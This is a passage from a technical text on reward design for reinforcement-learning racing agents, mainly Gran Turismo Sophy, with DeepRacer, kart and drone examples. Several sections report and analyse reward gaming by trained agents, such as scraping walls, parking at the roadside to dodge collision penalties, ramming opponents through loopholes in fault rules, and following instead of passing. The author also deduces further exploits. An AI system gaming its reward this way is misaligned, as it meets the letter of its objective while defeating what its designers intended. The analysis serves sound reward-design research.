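A fixed penalty for contact did not stop the wall-scraping that Fuchs and colleagues observed in training. Weak penalties had no effect, and stronger ones made the agents stand still.

The toy race shows how narrow the useful range of penalties can be. Suppose a skilled driver who scrapes round a corner touches the wall for ten decisions and saves one second, worth 40 points. Scraping still gains points if the fixed penalty is below 4 points per decision of contact. A beginner who drives at full speed but touches a wall at half of all decisions earns 4 points per decision and loses half the penalty on average, so parking scores better once the penalty exceeds 8 points. If the beginner touches a wall at every decision, parking scores better at any penalty above 4.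 In that case, no fixed penalty can deter the skilled driver from scraping without also stopping the beginner from driving.

Fuchs and colleagues solved the problem by making the penalty proportional to the square of the speed:

r = progress − 0.0005 × v²

at every step with wall contact. They justified the square by the loss of acceleration after hitting a wall, which depends on the car's energy. With progress in metres and speed in metres per second, a car scraping along at 10 m/s earns 1 point per decision and loses 0.05. At 40 m/s it earns 4 and loses 0.8. A slow beginner therefore always does better to keep moving, while a fast driver gives up a larger share of its progress.

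In the toy race this coefficient would be too small, since ten decisions of wall contact would subtract 8 points and save 40. In Gran Turismo hitting a wall also slows the car, and the agents trained with the penalty learned to brake for corners. A weight that works in one simulator may therefore fail in another where hitting a wall slows the car less.

Sophy's wall penalty has the same form as its usual off-course penalty, but uses time in contact instead of time off course. The vision-based agent's penalty is time in contact × speed, again with a weight of 10. Its stated purpose is to stop the agent from "exploiting walls to quickly change its direction of movement", which doesn't establish that the agent had done so. The 2026 superbike reward also multiplies contact time by speed. The accompanying text calls this penalty "kinetic-energy-based", although kinetic energy grows with the square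 of speed.

### Penalties for jerky steering

An agent that makes ten decisions a second can steer from side to side much more abruptly than a person would. Two penalties discourage this in the vision-based agent, and a hard limit prevents its steering angle from changing by more than 3 degrees per decision.

The steering-change penalty is the size of the latest change in radians, multiplied by a weight of 3. At the 3-degree limit it is 0.16 points, compared with 4 points of progress at 40 m/s. The steering-history penalty, which is meant to discourage inconsistent decisions over a short period, is much larger. It applies when two successive changes go in opposite directions and each exceeds 0.014 radians (0.8 degrees), and it rises along an S-shaped curve with the combined size of the two changes. With its weight of 5, the penalty is about 1.25 points just above the threshold and almost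 5 points for two changes of 3 degrees. A car at 40 m/s that reverses its steering this sharply at every decision loses more points than it gains from progress, while a car that turns steadily into a corner loses very few.

The printed formula needs correcting before use. It applies the penalty only when both changes are greater than the threshold and have opposite signs. Two positive numbers can't have opposite signs, so the penalty would always be zero. Applying the threshold to the absolute values of the changes fixes this. The published experiments do not include an agent trained without the steering penalties, so the size of the penalties' effect is unknown.

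The original Sophy had no steering penalty, but it had a related term for sliding tyres. For each tyre, the program multiplied the slip ratio, capped at 1, by the angle between the slip and the tyre's heading, then added the four results. The team included this term to help the agent learn, because a sliding car is harder to control. The later baseline that Ma and colleagues describe penalises both steering changes and frequent reversals. Their automatically generated rewards generally covered progress, collisions, track violations and passing, but only occasionally penalised steering.

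### What staying near a line does to speed

A designer can also keep a car on the road by rewarding it for staying near a chosen line. The 2021 experiments of Evans and colleagues compared this with rewards for progress and with a penalty for steering. Their line-following reward is

r = 0.04 × V cos θ − 0.004 × d

where V is speed as a fraction of the maximum, θ is the angle between the car's heading and the line, and d is the distance from the line as a fraction of the track's width. They tried it with the centreline and with the path of least curvature. The steering reward was −0.01 times the steering angle, as a fraction of its maximum. Each agent then drove the track empty and drove 1,000 laps with randomly placed obstacles.

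| Reward added | Empty track (s) | With obstacles (s) | Laps completed with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Progress, centreline | 8.5 | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Progress, least-curvature path | 9.6 | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Line-following, centreline | 9.5 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Line-following, least-curvature path | 8.5 | 8.8 | 94.3% |
| Steering penalty | 9.8 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

The line-following agent was a second slower on the empty track when it followed the centreline instead of the least-curvature path. It was safer among obstacles, however, failing about one lap in 1,000 instead of 57. With the progress rewards, the centreline was faster on the empty track, so the results do not support a general rule about which line to use. All the learned drivers kept away from the edges of the track and therefore took corners too tightly.

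The steering penalty gave the slowest laps of the five added rewards. Evans and colleagues had expected it to produce smooth, wide lines, but the agent stayed in the middle of the track and took a long path through the corners. This may have happened because the penalty is nearly the same for wide and tight lines. A 90-degree bend with a radius of 20 m is twice as long as one with a radius of 10 m but needs only about half the steering angle, so the total penalty at equal speed barely changes. Squaring the steering angle would make the penalty on the wider line about half that on the tighter one. Penalising changes in steering, as the reward for the vision-based Gran Turismo agent does, also favours the wider line, because the wheel turns less on the way into and out of the corner.

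Line-following rewards remain in use. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) combines a steering penalty with a progress reward that draws a one-tenth-scale car towards the centre of the track, and leaves racing lines to future work. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) instead computes a racing line in advance and rewards the car for matching its position, speed and heading. This avoids the slow centreline but discourages the agent from finding a line better than the computed one.

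### DeepRacer's advice on zigzagging

A reward for closeness to a line can cause weaving, because the car earns more reward by correcting every small drift. AWS's documentation for its DeepRacer model cars includes a sample reward to "prevent zig-zag". At each step, the car receives 1 point within 10 percent of the track's width from the centre, 0.5 points out to 25 percent and 0.1 points out to the edge. If the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees, the program multiplies the reward by 0.8.

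The reduction for steering hard is small compared with the reward for staying central. A car that steers hard and stays in the innermost band receives 0.8 points, while one that steers gently and drifts into the next band receives 0.5. The reduction applies only to steering angles greater than 15 degrees, and the default steering choices in AWS's *Action space and reward function* are 0, 15 and 30 degrees to either side. A car that alternates between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right therefore avoids the reduction. According to a comment in the sample code, users should adjust the threshold to their own steering choices. With the default choices, it should be below 15 degrees.

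The sample also gives no reward for speed. A car moving at 0.4 m/s collects twice as many rewards per lap as one at 0.8 m/s. Another AWS sample gives full reward anywhere safely inside the borders and lets the agent find its own path, which removes the incentive to keep correcting towards the centre. AWS warns that this version is likely to take longer to train. It also needs a separate reward for speed.

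### Limiting lane changes

With opponents on the track, weaving can be deliberate. A leader who swerves across a straight can make it impossible for the car behind to pass safely. *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a rule from real racing. It divided the track into lanes and allowed each driver only a fixed number of lane changes per straight, with no limit in curves.

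Their karts raced in a simulator. In the main version, a planner searched through possible lanes and speeds at upcoming checkpoints and rejected plans that broke the limit. A learned driver then followed the plan. At every step its reward included:

- a reward for speed, as a fraction of top speed
- a reward for moving towards the next checkpoint
- a penalty while on a straight with the lane-change limit exceeded
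- a penalty for each distance sensor that detected a wall too close
- a penalty for being too close to another kart, with an extra charge for one in front

At each checkpoint it also included:

- a reward for passing it, a quarter smaller for the second kart to arrive
- a reward for the time left in the race
- a reward for matching the planned lane and speed
- a penalty for driving in reverse

As written, the lane-change penalty does not discourage further swerving once a kart exceeds the limit, because the kart loses the same amount at every step until the straight ends, however often it swerves. Penalizing each extra lane change would keep discouraging swerves. The printed formula for counting lane changes also resets the count to zero at any step without a lane change, so the count would almost never reach the limit if the formula were implemented literally. The count should reset only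 when the kart enters a new section of track.

On the training oval, the driver with the planner averaged 0.26 illegal lane changes per race, compared with 0.29 for a driver trained to follow a fixed racing line and 3.3 for one with no plan. All three were trained with the same kinds of reward terms but different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the planner's effect.

The planner alone did not prevent illegal lane changes either. Thakkar and colleagues paired it with a conventional controller that had no lane-change penalty, and that version made 2.2 illegal changes per oval race. They attribute this to the planner updating only once a second, which made the controller swerve across the track to follow each new plan. The learned driver smoothed out such jumps. The weaving of the driver without a plan looks more like poor learning than a successful exploit, since that driver won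 only one of its 100 races against the driver with the planner.

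## Penalising collisions between cars

A limit on lane changes restrains blocking, but a driver can also gain places by ramming. Rewards for racing against other cars therefore usually include a penalty for contact. This penalty is harder to design than one for hitting a wall, because when two cars touch, either driver or neither may be at fault. Stewards can judge this in a race, but they cannot watch the thousands of hours of an agent's training. Sony AI's developers first penalised Gran Turismo Sophy for every contact, then only for contact it had caused, and finally combined the two penalties.

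### What a contact flag leaves out

Gran Turismo's contact flag is the same for both cars, so it doesn't show which one is to blame. Suppose two cars approach a corner at 40 m/s with 1 m between them. The leader brakes at 10 m/s², and the follower does the same 0.2 seconds later. By then the leader is 2 m/s slower and the gap is 0.8 m, so the cars touch 0.4 seconds later. The data show two cars touching, one ahead of the other, with a speed difference of 2 m/s. They would be the same whether the leader had misjudged the corner, slowed for a car further ahead or braked early on purpose to get the follower into trouble.

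A steward would consider what happened before the contact. According to Wurman and colleagues, stewards also consider how the contact affects both cars in the following moments, the rules are ambiguous, and small accidental touches are common and acceptable. Sophy's reward compares only two successive states, a tenth of a second apart. A designer could store a longer history, but would still need a rule for judging the collision from it.

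### Timid agents and roadside waiting

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the penalty developed. At first the developers penalised the agent for any collision and tested it against some of the best racers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. The agent was sometimes too cautious, braking as opponents passed it and braking more than necessary when following another car. Human rivals who noticed this could have bullied it out of the way.

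To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. Against both humans and the game's built-in drivers, it pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the others to pass and then drove alone. It avoided the penalties and still earned reward for progress, but it no longer competed with the other cars. This is an observed exploit, although the team provoked it deliberately.

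In the toy race, waiting for 5 seconds forfeits 200 points of progress. If staying in traffic carries a 10 percent chance of a collision, it costs a tenth of the collision penalty on average, so waiting pays once the penalty exceeds 2,000 points. In general,

break-even penalty = points lost by giving way / reduction in the chance of a collision

Slowing down becomes worthwhile at a much lower collision penalty than parking does. An agent that slows down enough to lose half a second gives up 20 points. If that reduces its chance of a collision from 10 to 5 percent, its expected reward rises once the penalty exceeds 400 points. A designer who keeps raising the penalty should therefore see hesitant driving long before any agent parks.

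These figures leave out discounting, which reduces the loss from waiting to about 158 points. They also leave out the time lost in a collision. If a collision spins the car and it loses 5 seconds, the break-even penalty for waiting falls from 2,000 to 1,800. A reward for passing raises the break-even penalty, because a waiting car loses points for every rival that passes it.

The chance of a collision also depends on skill, and the early agents had poor information about rival cars. One version measured the distance to other cars along up to two dozen virtual rays. The rays could miss a car between them, and the distances did not directly show whether a car was speeding up or slowing down. The developers then tried a grid around the car, and finally settled on lists of the cars ahead and behind, with their positions, velocities and accelerations. These lists, along with larger networks, better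 learning algorithms and more varied practice, let Sophy drive safely much closer to other cars.

A more skilled driver can tolerate a larger penalty. If better driving cuts the chance of a collision in the toy race from 10 to 2 percent, the penalty above which waiting is the better choice rises from 2,000 to 10,000. This helps explain why a penalty for all contact made the early agents timid but could return later without the same effect.

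### Loopholes in the fault rules

After the first tests, the team tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it had caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which driver was to blame, but had too few labelled collisions. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and conversations with esports stewards. Every variation left loopholes, and the agent learned to hit opponents without being penalised.

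The result became obvious just over a week before the July 2021 race, when the agents in an internal test crashed into Polyphony Digital's racers to push them out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The feedback was that stewards would disqualify such agents from the real event. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the agents as crashing into opponents "on purpose", but this can be explained without any intention to harm, because training will favour a collision that gains ground and goes unpenalised.

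Sony AI does not list the loopholes, but simple fault rules have gaps that are easy to deduce:

- If the car behind always pays, a leader can brake hard or cut across the follower for free.
- If the car that changes its line pays, a driver can hold a line that leaves the rival no road.
- If the charge depends on closing speed, a driver can match the rival's speed first and then lean on it.

A more accurate rule does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a rule judges 95 percent of ordinary collisions correctly. Those collisions came from drivers who were not trying to exploit the rule, whereas training pushes an agent towards whichever kinds of misjudged collision increase its reward. A classifier would have the same problem, even with plenty of labelled data.

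### The three charges in the final reward

In the week before the race, the team changed the reward to a small charge for any contact plus larger charges for worse offences, and trained new agents. Wurman and colleagues give the formulas, which in simplified notation are:

any collision = −max cᵢ

rear-end = −Σ cᵢ × aᵢ × |v − vᵢ|²

unsporting collision = −max uᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if Sophy's car is touching opponent i and 0 otherwise. Likewise, aᵢ is 1 if that opponent is ahead, and uᵢ is 1 if the contact counts as unsporting. The velocities of the two cars are v and vᵢ. The maximum and the sum run over all opponents, and each term has its own weight.

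The any-collision term subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step with contact, so leaning on a car for a second is penalised ten times as much as a tap that lasts one step. Touching two cars at once is penalised no more than touching one. The term also penalises a driver who matches a rival's speed before pushing, a case in which the rear-end term is zero.

Before weighting, the rear-end term rises from 4 at a speed difference of 2 m/s to 100 at 10 m/s. The developers added it because hitting a car from behind was one of the more common ways to make an opponent lose control and to get a penalty from the stewards. The karts that Thakkar and colleagues trained in 2022 also received an extra penalty for getting too close to a kart in front.

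The unsporting term applied only at Sarthe, where raising the any-collision penalty had made the agent very timid. It penalised Sophy for rear-ending or sideswiping an opponent on a straight, and for any collision in a curve unless an opponent had hit Sophy from behind. The table shows how the three terms, as described in the article, apply to some contacts at Sarthe.

| Contact | Any collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
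|---|---|---|---|
| Sophy hits the car ahead on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An opponent hits Sophy from behind | Yes | No | No |
| A rival half a length ahead turns into Sophy in a curve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rival half a length behind turns into Sophy in a curve | Yes | No | Yes |

Sophy receives a penalty in every row, although only the first collision is clearly its fault. The rear-end term depends on which car is ahead along the track, so it also penalises Sophy when the car ahead moves sideways into it. The other two tracks lacked the unsporting term, so a Sophy car that was slightly ahead and moved across on a rival there would have received only the any-collision penalty. This gap is deduced from the formulas and is not a reported exploit.

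In the July event, Sophy's cars received two collision penalties and one warning, and the human drivers received one penalty. The agents no longer drove wildly, but they were now too cautious. The developers told *Nature*'s referees that Sophy had been timid around other cars and once, at Sarthe, had slowed down and moved over to let Tomoaki Yamanaka pass.

Sony AI illustrates the later balance with a moment from the October event when Sophy runs alongside an opponent on a straight. When the developers move Sophy's car closer to the opponent in a copy of that scene, the network still predicts a good return for driving straight on, but a much lower one for steering into the opponent. In this scene, at least, the agent had learned to avoid causing contact without shying away from another car.

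The start at Sarthe remained difficult, because eight cars accelerated from a standstill straight into a chicane. Eight copies of Sophy might get through it fairly smoothly, but when humans were also racing there was always some bumping. After trying many variations of the reward, the developers used a policy that the test drivers found acceptable for the first 2,100 m, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the Sophy car that started first collided with a human driver's car in the chicane and fell to last place, though it recovered to win.

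### Removing the charges

Wurman and colleagues tested the collision terms by training one version of the agent without the any-collision term and another with no collision terms at all. They raced teams of four against four copies of the October Sophy at Sarthe and averaged the results over ten races of seven laps. The eight finishing positions were worth 39 points in total, so 19.5 points meant a tie. They also counted "questionable collisions", a rough estimate of contacts that might lead to penalties.

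The agents became notably more aggressive as the developers removed penalty terms, and test drivers and stewards judged both reduced versions much too unsportsmanlike. The version without the any-collision term matters most for the argument about blame, because the judges rejected it even though it still penalised rear-ending opponents and unsporting contact. It is the closest thing in the Sophy work to a controlled test of penalising only the more obvious offences.

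The count of questionable collisions has the same weakness as the fault rules, since it relies on an estimate from game data of whether a contact deserved a penalty. The human verdicts don't depend on that estimate, but they are subjective. The comparison also covers only one very fast track, with copies of Sophy as the opponents.

### The same reward with different opponents

A companion experiment kept the October set-up but changed the cars that the agents trained against. Sony AI used three groups of opponents:

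- only the game's built-in drivers
- earlier agents that were prone to cause accidents
- a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents, as in Sophy's own training

The team trained five agents from scratch with each group and again tested them against the October Sophy in four-against-four races at Sarthe. They used the final policy from each training run instead of hand-picking the best one, so the results are closer to what a designer should expect from an ordinary run.

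Agents trained with the mixture had the best team scores and the fewest questionable collisions. Those trained only against built-in drivers scored moderately and caused many collisions. Those trained among aggressive drivers kept away from other cars and were not very competitive. On the published charts, the scale for questionable collisions runs to 50 in this experiment and to 120 in the one that removed the collision penalties, so removing the penalties probably affected contact more than changing the training opponents did.

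The penalty was the same for all three groups, but its expected cost depends on how often cars collide. With made-up chances of a collision in the toy race, the break-even penalties for waiting 5 seconds are:

| Opponents in training | Chance of a collision | Waiting pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1% | 20,000 points |
| Mixed | 10% | 2,000 points |
| Aggressive | 40% | 500 points |

With a penalty of 1,000 points, an agent should stay in traffic among predictable or mixed opponents and wait among aggressive ones. Sony AI compares the avoidance it saw to "learned helplessness", because the agents had learned that a collision was likely whenever another car was near. Penalising all contact adds to this effect. The agents would have had less reason to keep away if a perfect fault rule had ensured they were not penalised for their opponents' mistakes, though the experiment did not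 test this.

The agents that trained against built-in drivers had a different problem, because they had learned how close they could safely drive to one kind of opponent and then raced another that braked and turned differently. Their collisions reduced their reward, so they look more like mistakes than exploits. A larger penalty might have made these agents leave more room, but they could not have learned from it how unfamiliar opponents behave. Sony AI chose Sophy's training opponents by hand for this reason.

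### Later Gran Turismo rewards

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a simpler collision penalty. It adds a fixed term for contact, with a weight of 6, to the square of the speed difference, with a weight of 0.5. Neither term depends on who was at fault or which car was ahead. The agent gets 1 point per metre of progress.

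If speeds are in metres per second and the fixed penalty applies at every decision with contact, a half-second touch at equal speeds loses 30 points. If the speeds differ by 10 m/s, the impact adds 50, for a total of 80. In the toy race, waiting at the roadside for 5 seconds loses 200 points, so it would score worse than driving on even if driving on made a collision certain.

Penalties this small could instead make ramming worthwhile. The same reward gives 3 points for each metre gained on a nearby rival. An agent that knocks a rival from 5 m ahead to 20 m behind earns 75 points, and the penalty for a half-second push at equal speeds is only 30, which leaves a net gain of 45. A clean pass would earn 75. If the push always works, it is the better choice for an agent with less than a 60 percent chance of passing cleanly. This exploit is deduced from the weights and was not reported in the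 experiments.

The researchers also measured how long the agent spent touching other cars in four-lap races against the built-in drivers. They took one saved policy from each of three training runs and raced each policy 500 times per track. To qualify, a policy had to spend less time in contact than the worst result of a human champion, Mikail Hizal.

On the narrow Tokyo Expressway track, the agent won by larger margins than Hizal, another expert and a version of Sophy trained only against built-in drivers. The researchers suggest that the camera image helped it judge gaps, because the image shows which way other cars are facing, whereas Sophy treats each car as a single point. At Spa, the agent matched Sophy and beat both humans. At Sarthe, it spent more time in contact than either Hizal or Sophy, which receives the exact positions of nearby cars. The researchers say most collisions happened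 at the first corner.

The comparison with Hizal is rough, since each human drove only three trials per track and could restart after a spin. Contact time also doesn't measure who was at fault. The larger uncertainty is how the agent would treat other opponents. It trained and raced only against built-in drivers, and in Sony AI's earlier experiment, agents trained that way caused many collisions when they raced against Sophy. The researchers leave races against top human drivers to future work.

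Sony AI has also returned to judging fault. Ma and colleagues describe a later Sophy reward with a "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault". If Sophy is at fault, it is penalised by the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities. The reward still includes a constant penalty for any collision, so contact is penalised even if the fault rule has a loophole. To evaluate their own agents, Ma and colleagues again used total contact time. They trained five Sophy agents, set the limit at the longest contact time among them, and counted any agent that exceeded it as finishing last.

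Sophy now also races against the public in Gran Turismo 7. According to Sony AI, version 3.0 arrived in the game in December 2025, and the earlier 2.1 release was meant to give both beginners and advanced players an achievable, enjoyable race. One fixed level of aggression may not suit both groups.

*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gran Turismo agent whose aggressiveness a user can change after training. Two numbers set the size of a penalty region around each opponent. The training program picks new values at the start of each run and includes them in the agent's observations, so a single network learns to drive with many different regions. A user who enlarges the region should get a driver that leaves opponents more room.

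A penalty region can discourage dangerous driving before any contact occurs, but it can also penalise a car that has done nothing wrong if another driver crowds it into the region. The paper's main Gran Turismo experiments concern tyre wear and fuel, so they do not show how the aggressiveness setting affects collisions or stewards' decisions.

### Whether innocent drivers should pay

One argument for penalising only the driver at fault is that race stewards do the same. An agent penalised for its opponents' mistakes has a reason to give way to bad drivers, and a human who discovers this can make it yield by driving aggressively. Such penalties also add noise to learning, because the agent sometimes receives them after doing everything right.

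One reason to penalise all contact between cars is that the agent then cannot escape the penalty by making a collision look like another driver's fault. The penalty is also easy to compute, and even a driver who is not at fault can often avoid a collision by leaving a little more room.

Penalising every car in a collision, regardless of fault, makes most sense in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself. The same policy drives both cars, so it always receives the penalty for the collisions it causes. In a mixed field, some of the penalties are for the mistakes of drivers that the training cannot change. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) penalises collisions this way in ordinary driving. Each simulated car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for every collision, whoever caused it. A car that reaches its goal after one collision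 finishes with 0.25 points, still more than it would get by standing still, but a second collision takes it to −0.5.

The Sophy evidence favours a small penalty for all contact and a larger one for clear offences. It doesn't show that judging blame can't work, because the rules that failed were handmade and based on little data. But the later Sophy reward kept a flat penalty even with a more elaborate fault rule, which is sensible because the flat penalty limits how much an agent can gain from the rule's mistakes.

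That charge has a lower and an upper limit. If a push that the fault rule misses gains 50 points in the toy race, the flat charge must exceed 50 points per collision. With a 10 percent chance of a collision in traffic, it should also stay below about 400 points, because above that the car scores more by slowing down to halve the risk. Among aggressive opponents, with a 40 percent chance of a collision, the upper limit falls to 100 points, which leaves a range of only 50 to 100. If the opponents are worse still, the range can disappear, and the designer then needs better opponents or a better way of judging fault.

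## Rewarding passing, rank and winning

A collision penalty discourages a car from getting close to its rivals, and a reward for progress alone gives it little incentive to pass them. When Wurman and colleagues trained Gran Turismo Sophy mainly on progress, it followed fast opponents instead of passing them. This is an observed exploit, because a car can earn a high return this way without winning.

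### Why following pays

Suppose the toy car catches a rival that drives at 39 m/s. Staying behind earns 3.9 points per decision, or 390 discounted points, compared with 400 on a clear road, so a pass gains 10 points. If the attempt carries a 5 percent risk of a crash that ends the race and loses 400 points, the risk costs 20 points on average. Following is therefore 10 points better, and the agent will keep following until a passing bonus adds more than 10 points on average. In general,

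break-even bonus = chance of a crash × points lost in a crash − progress gained by passing

The result depends on the rival's speed. Behind a car travelling at 38 m/s, following earns only 380 points, the same as the average return from trying to pass. The toy agent therefore follows rivals up to 5 percent slower than itself and passes slower ones. A more skilled agent with a 2 percent risk of crashing would pass the 39 m/s car without any bonus.

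A collision penalty has the opposite effect. If a crash also incurs a 200-point penalty, the average loss per attempt rises by 10 points and the bonus needed doubles to 20. A designer who raises the collision penalty may therefore have to raise the reward for passing too.

### Paying for ground gained

Sophy's passing bonus pays for distance gained on nearby opponents, not for the moment of passing. In simplified notation, it is

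r = Σ (dᵢ − dᵢ′)

where dᵢ is the distance along the centreline from Sophy to opponent i before the step, and dᵢ′ is the same distance after it. Both are negative if the opponent is behind. An opponent counts only if it is at most 40 m ahead or 20 m behind, either before or after the step. A car that comes from 40 m behind a rival to 20 m in front earns 60 points before weighting. If the rival then gains ground, Sophy loses points at the same rate, which gives it a reason to defend its position.

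A fixed bonus for each pass would open a different loophole. Suppose the toy car earns 50 points whenever it passes a rival and loses nothing when the rival passes it. If it eases off for half a second to let the rival through, it loses 20 points of progress, then earns 50 by passing again. Each round gains 30 points, and any bonus above 20 makes the trick worthwhile. With a symmetric bonus, the car also loses 50 points when the rival passes it, so each round leaves it 20 points worse off. Wurman and colleagues made the bonus symmetric to rule out such loops, but they do not report an agent that used one.

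The edge of the distance window needs the same care. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* uses Sophy's window with a weight of 3, but its printed formula applies the window only to the distance after the step. A car that closes from 40.5 m to 39.5 m behind a rival earns 3 points and loses nothing if it then falls back to 40.5 m. This leak is deduced from the formula and is too small to matter much. Limiting each distance to between −20 m and 40 m before subtracting makes the gains and losses cancel exactly.

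Summing over opponents has a larger effect. With a weight of 3, gaining a metre on one nearby rival earns 4 points, including 1 for progress, while gaining it on five rivals at once earns 16. The collision penalties do not grow with the number of cars nearby, so in a crowd they are smaller relative to the reward for passing. This may be one reason most of that agent's collisions at Sarthe happened at the first corner, although a crowded corner is also harder to drive.

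Sophy's developers tested the passing bonus by training agents without it. Teams of four of these agents averaged 14.9 of the 39 available points against a slightly weaker version of Sophy, while teams trained with the full reward averaged 19.7. This suggests that the bonus helped, though team scores do not measure how often the agents followed other cars.

A bonus also doesn't help the agent learn to handle situations it rarely meets. A slingshot pass, in which a car builds speed in a rival's slipstream and then pulls out, needs a rival ahead on a long straight, which may happen only a few times in a race, or never. If the rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. The developers therefore started some training runs just before a possible pass and used simple controllers to make the opponents take particular lines.

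### Passing too early

In *Nature*'s peer review file, the referee J. Christian Gerdes argued that the passing reward covers too short a period. In the July 2021 race at the Seaside track, three Sophy cars ended up close together and fell behind the rest until one broke free after about 350 seconds. Gerdes suspected that mistimed attempts to pass were the cause. He wrote that an experienced driver would follow the car in front, catch the pack and plan a pass for a corner where that car is slow, rather than fight for seventh place.

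The discount factor partly supports this objection. Suppose Sophy can pass now but will lose the place again after 10 seconds, or can wait 10 seconds and pass for good. At its discount factor of 0.9896, reward 10 seconds away keeps 35 percent of its value. The early pass earns 60 points and later loses 60, which discounts to 21, for a net value of 39. The lasting pass is worth 21. If the hold and the wait are equally long, the early pass is better on the passing reward alone whenever they last more than about 6.6 seconds.

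Passing rewards can leave a whole group of cars worse off. When three cars swap places at close range, their passing rewards cancel out, because each metre one car gains is lost by another, but all three lose progress by fighting for position. Each still has a reason to fight, since a car that gives way is the only one penalised for being passed.

The developers agreed that Sophy raced tactically and not strategically, but they gave other reasons for the July result. They said the agent was timid near other cars, started poorly and failed to use its speed when a rival was 50 to 70 m ahead. That last range is just outside the 40 m window. A car 60 m behind that closes at 2 m/s needs 10 seconds to reach the window, and discounting over that time removes most of the passing reward's present value. The developers do not make this connection, and they addressed the weakness by changing the training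 scenarios.

Gerdes also criticised an attempt to pass at the end of a straight, which left Sophy on the outside of the next corner. The developers replied that the July agent had trained against slightly weaker opponents, against whom the move might have worked. Trying it also had little downside, because the race did not simulate tyre wear or fuel use. Nobody tested a longer horizon with the same reward, so Gerdes's explanation of the Seaside race remains plausible but unconfirmed.

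### Shaping with several agents

Potential-based shaping does not change a single agent's best policy. With several agents, its effect on the Nash equilibria matters instead. In a Nash equilibrium, each driver's policy is a best response to the other drivers' policies. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, no matter how many of the agents receive it.

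The proof fixes the policies of all agents but one. The remaining agent then faces a single-agent problem, in which shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. Repeating the argument for each agent shows that the shaped game has the same equilibria as the original.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a game for two agents. One of them first chooses between a safe branch, worth 9 points, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 points if they pick matching actions and lose 10 if they do not. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Over 100 repetitions of the training, the results were:

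| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching in all cases |
| Potential that favours a mismatch | The safe branch |
| Bonus for a mismatch, not potential-based | The mismatch |

A misleading potential pushed the agents to a worse equilibrium but could not make the mismatch an equilibrium, whereas the ordinary bonus did. Similarly, when two cars approach a gap wide enough for only one, either may give way, and a potential that favours being ahead could affect which car learns to do so.

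Sophy's passing bonus, like plain course progress, resembles shaping but lacks the discount factor γ. If L′ is the lead over a rival in metres after a step, the bonus exceeds the shaping reward by (1 − γ)L′. With γ = 0.99, a car 20 m ahead receives an extra 0.2 points per step, and a car 40 m behind loses 0.4.

This difference allows the bonus to stop an agent from following. If progress is the real objective and following is the best response to a fast rival, it remains the best response under shaping, so the designer has to change the objective to prevent it. If the objective is already a reward for winning, shaping with the lead as the potential can guide learning without changing the equilibria, provided that every final state has a potential of zero. The 2011 proof also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko,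 2012) considers potentials that change.

### Paying for places and results

A designer can also reward a car for the place it holds. In the toy race, a reward of 0.1 points per decision for being ahead of the 39 m/s rival is worth 10 discounted points, just enough to cancel the advantage of following. A car gains nothing extra by dropping back to pass again, because it loses the reward while it is behind. But the reward changes only when a car takes the place, so a beginner gets no credit for closing a 30 m gap.

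Rewarding only the win is closest to what most designers want, but discounting weakens that reward. A 1,000-point reward at the end of a lap is worth less than 7 points at the start, so it could not outweigh the 10-point advantage of following there. In a race of several laps, the agent would have almost no reason to pass until the last lap. To address this, one recent drone study rewards leading at each gate and at the end of each lap, while another relies mostly on progress and adds a small reward for rank.

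### Drones rewarded for leading

Pasumarti and colleagues raced two small drones through a series of gates with these rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap first | 50 |
| Crash that ends the run | −2 |
| Other contact, per step | −0.1 |

Another penalty discourages fast rotation. The printed formulas give it two minus signs, which would make it a reward, but this is probably a mistake.

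The paper calls this reward sparse, and it gives no points for moving towards a gate. But a lap of either track has six gate passages and takes roughly five or six seconds, so a competent drone earns points about once a second even when it is behind. The reward is simpler than Sophy's but is still a hand-weighted sum.

Leading for a whole lap earns 110 points and following earns 30. Suppose a drone that is behind can either follow for the lap or try a move that will put it in front for the whole lap, with a probability q of crashing at once. Leaving aside discounting, later laps and the rotation penalty, the move pays if

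(1 − q) × 110 − 2q > 30

which holds for any risk below 71 percent. The reward gives the drone a strong reason not to follow, but also a reason to take large risks.

The study compared four training set-ups:

- a dense reward for a drone training alone, based on progress towards the next gate
- the sparse reward for a drone training alone
- the dense reward plus an overtaking term for two drones training together
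- the sparse reward for two drones training together, the method that the researchers propose

The overtaking term has the same form as the Gran Turismo one, with a window from 10 m ahead to 5 m behind. When two drones trained together, the researchers kept the one that earned more reward and discarded the other.

First, the drones that had trained without an opponent flew 50 simulated runs of three laps on each track. One track was a figure of eight and the other a more complex course with a dive between two gates. Each had a version with obstacles, placed so that a drone had to move away from the next gate before reaching it.

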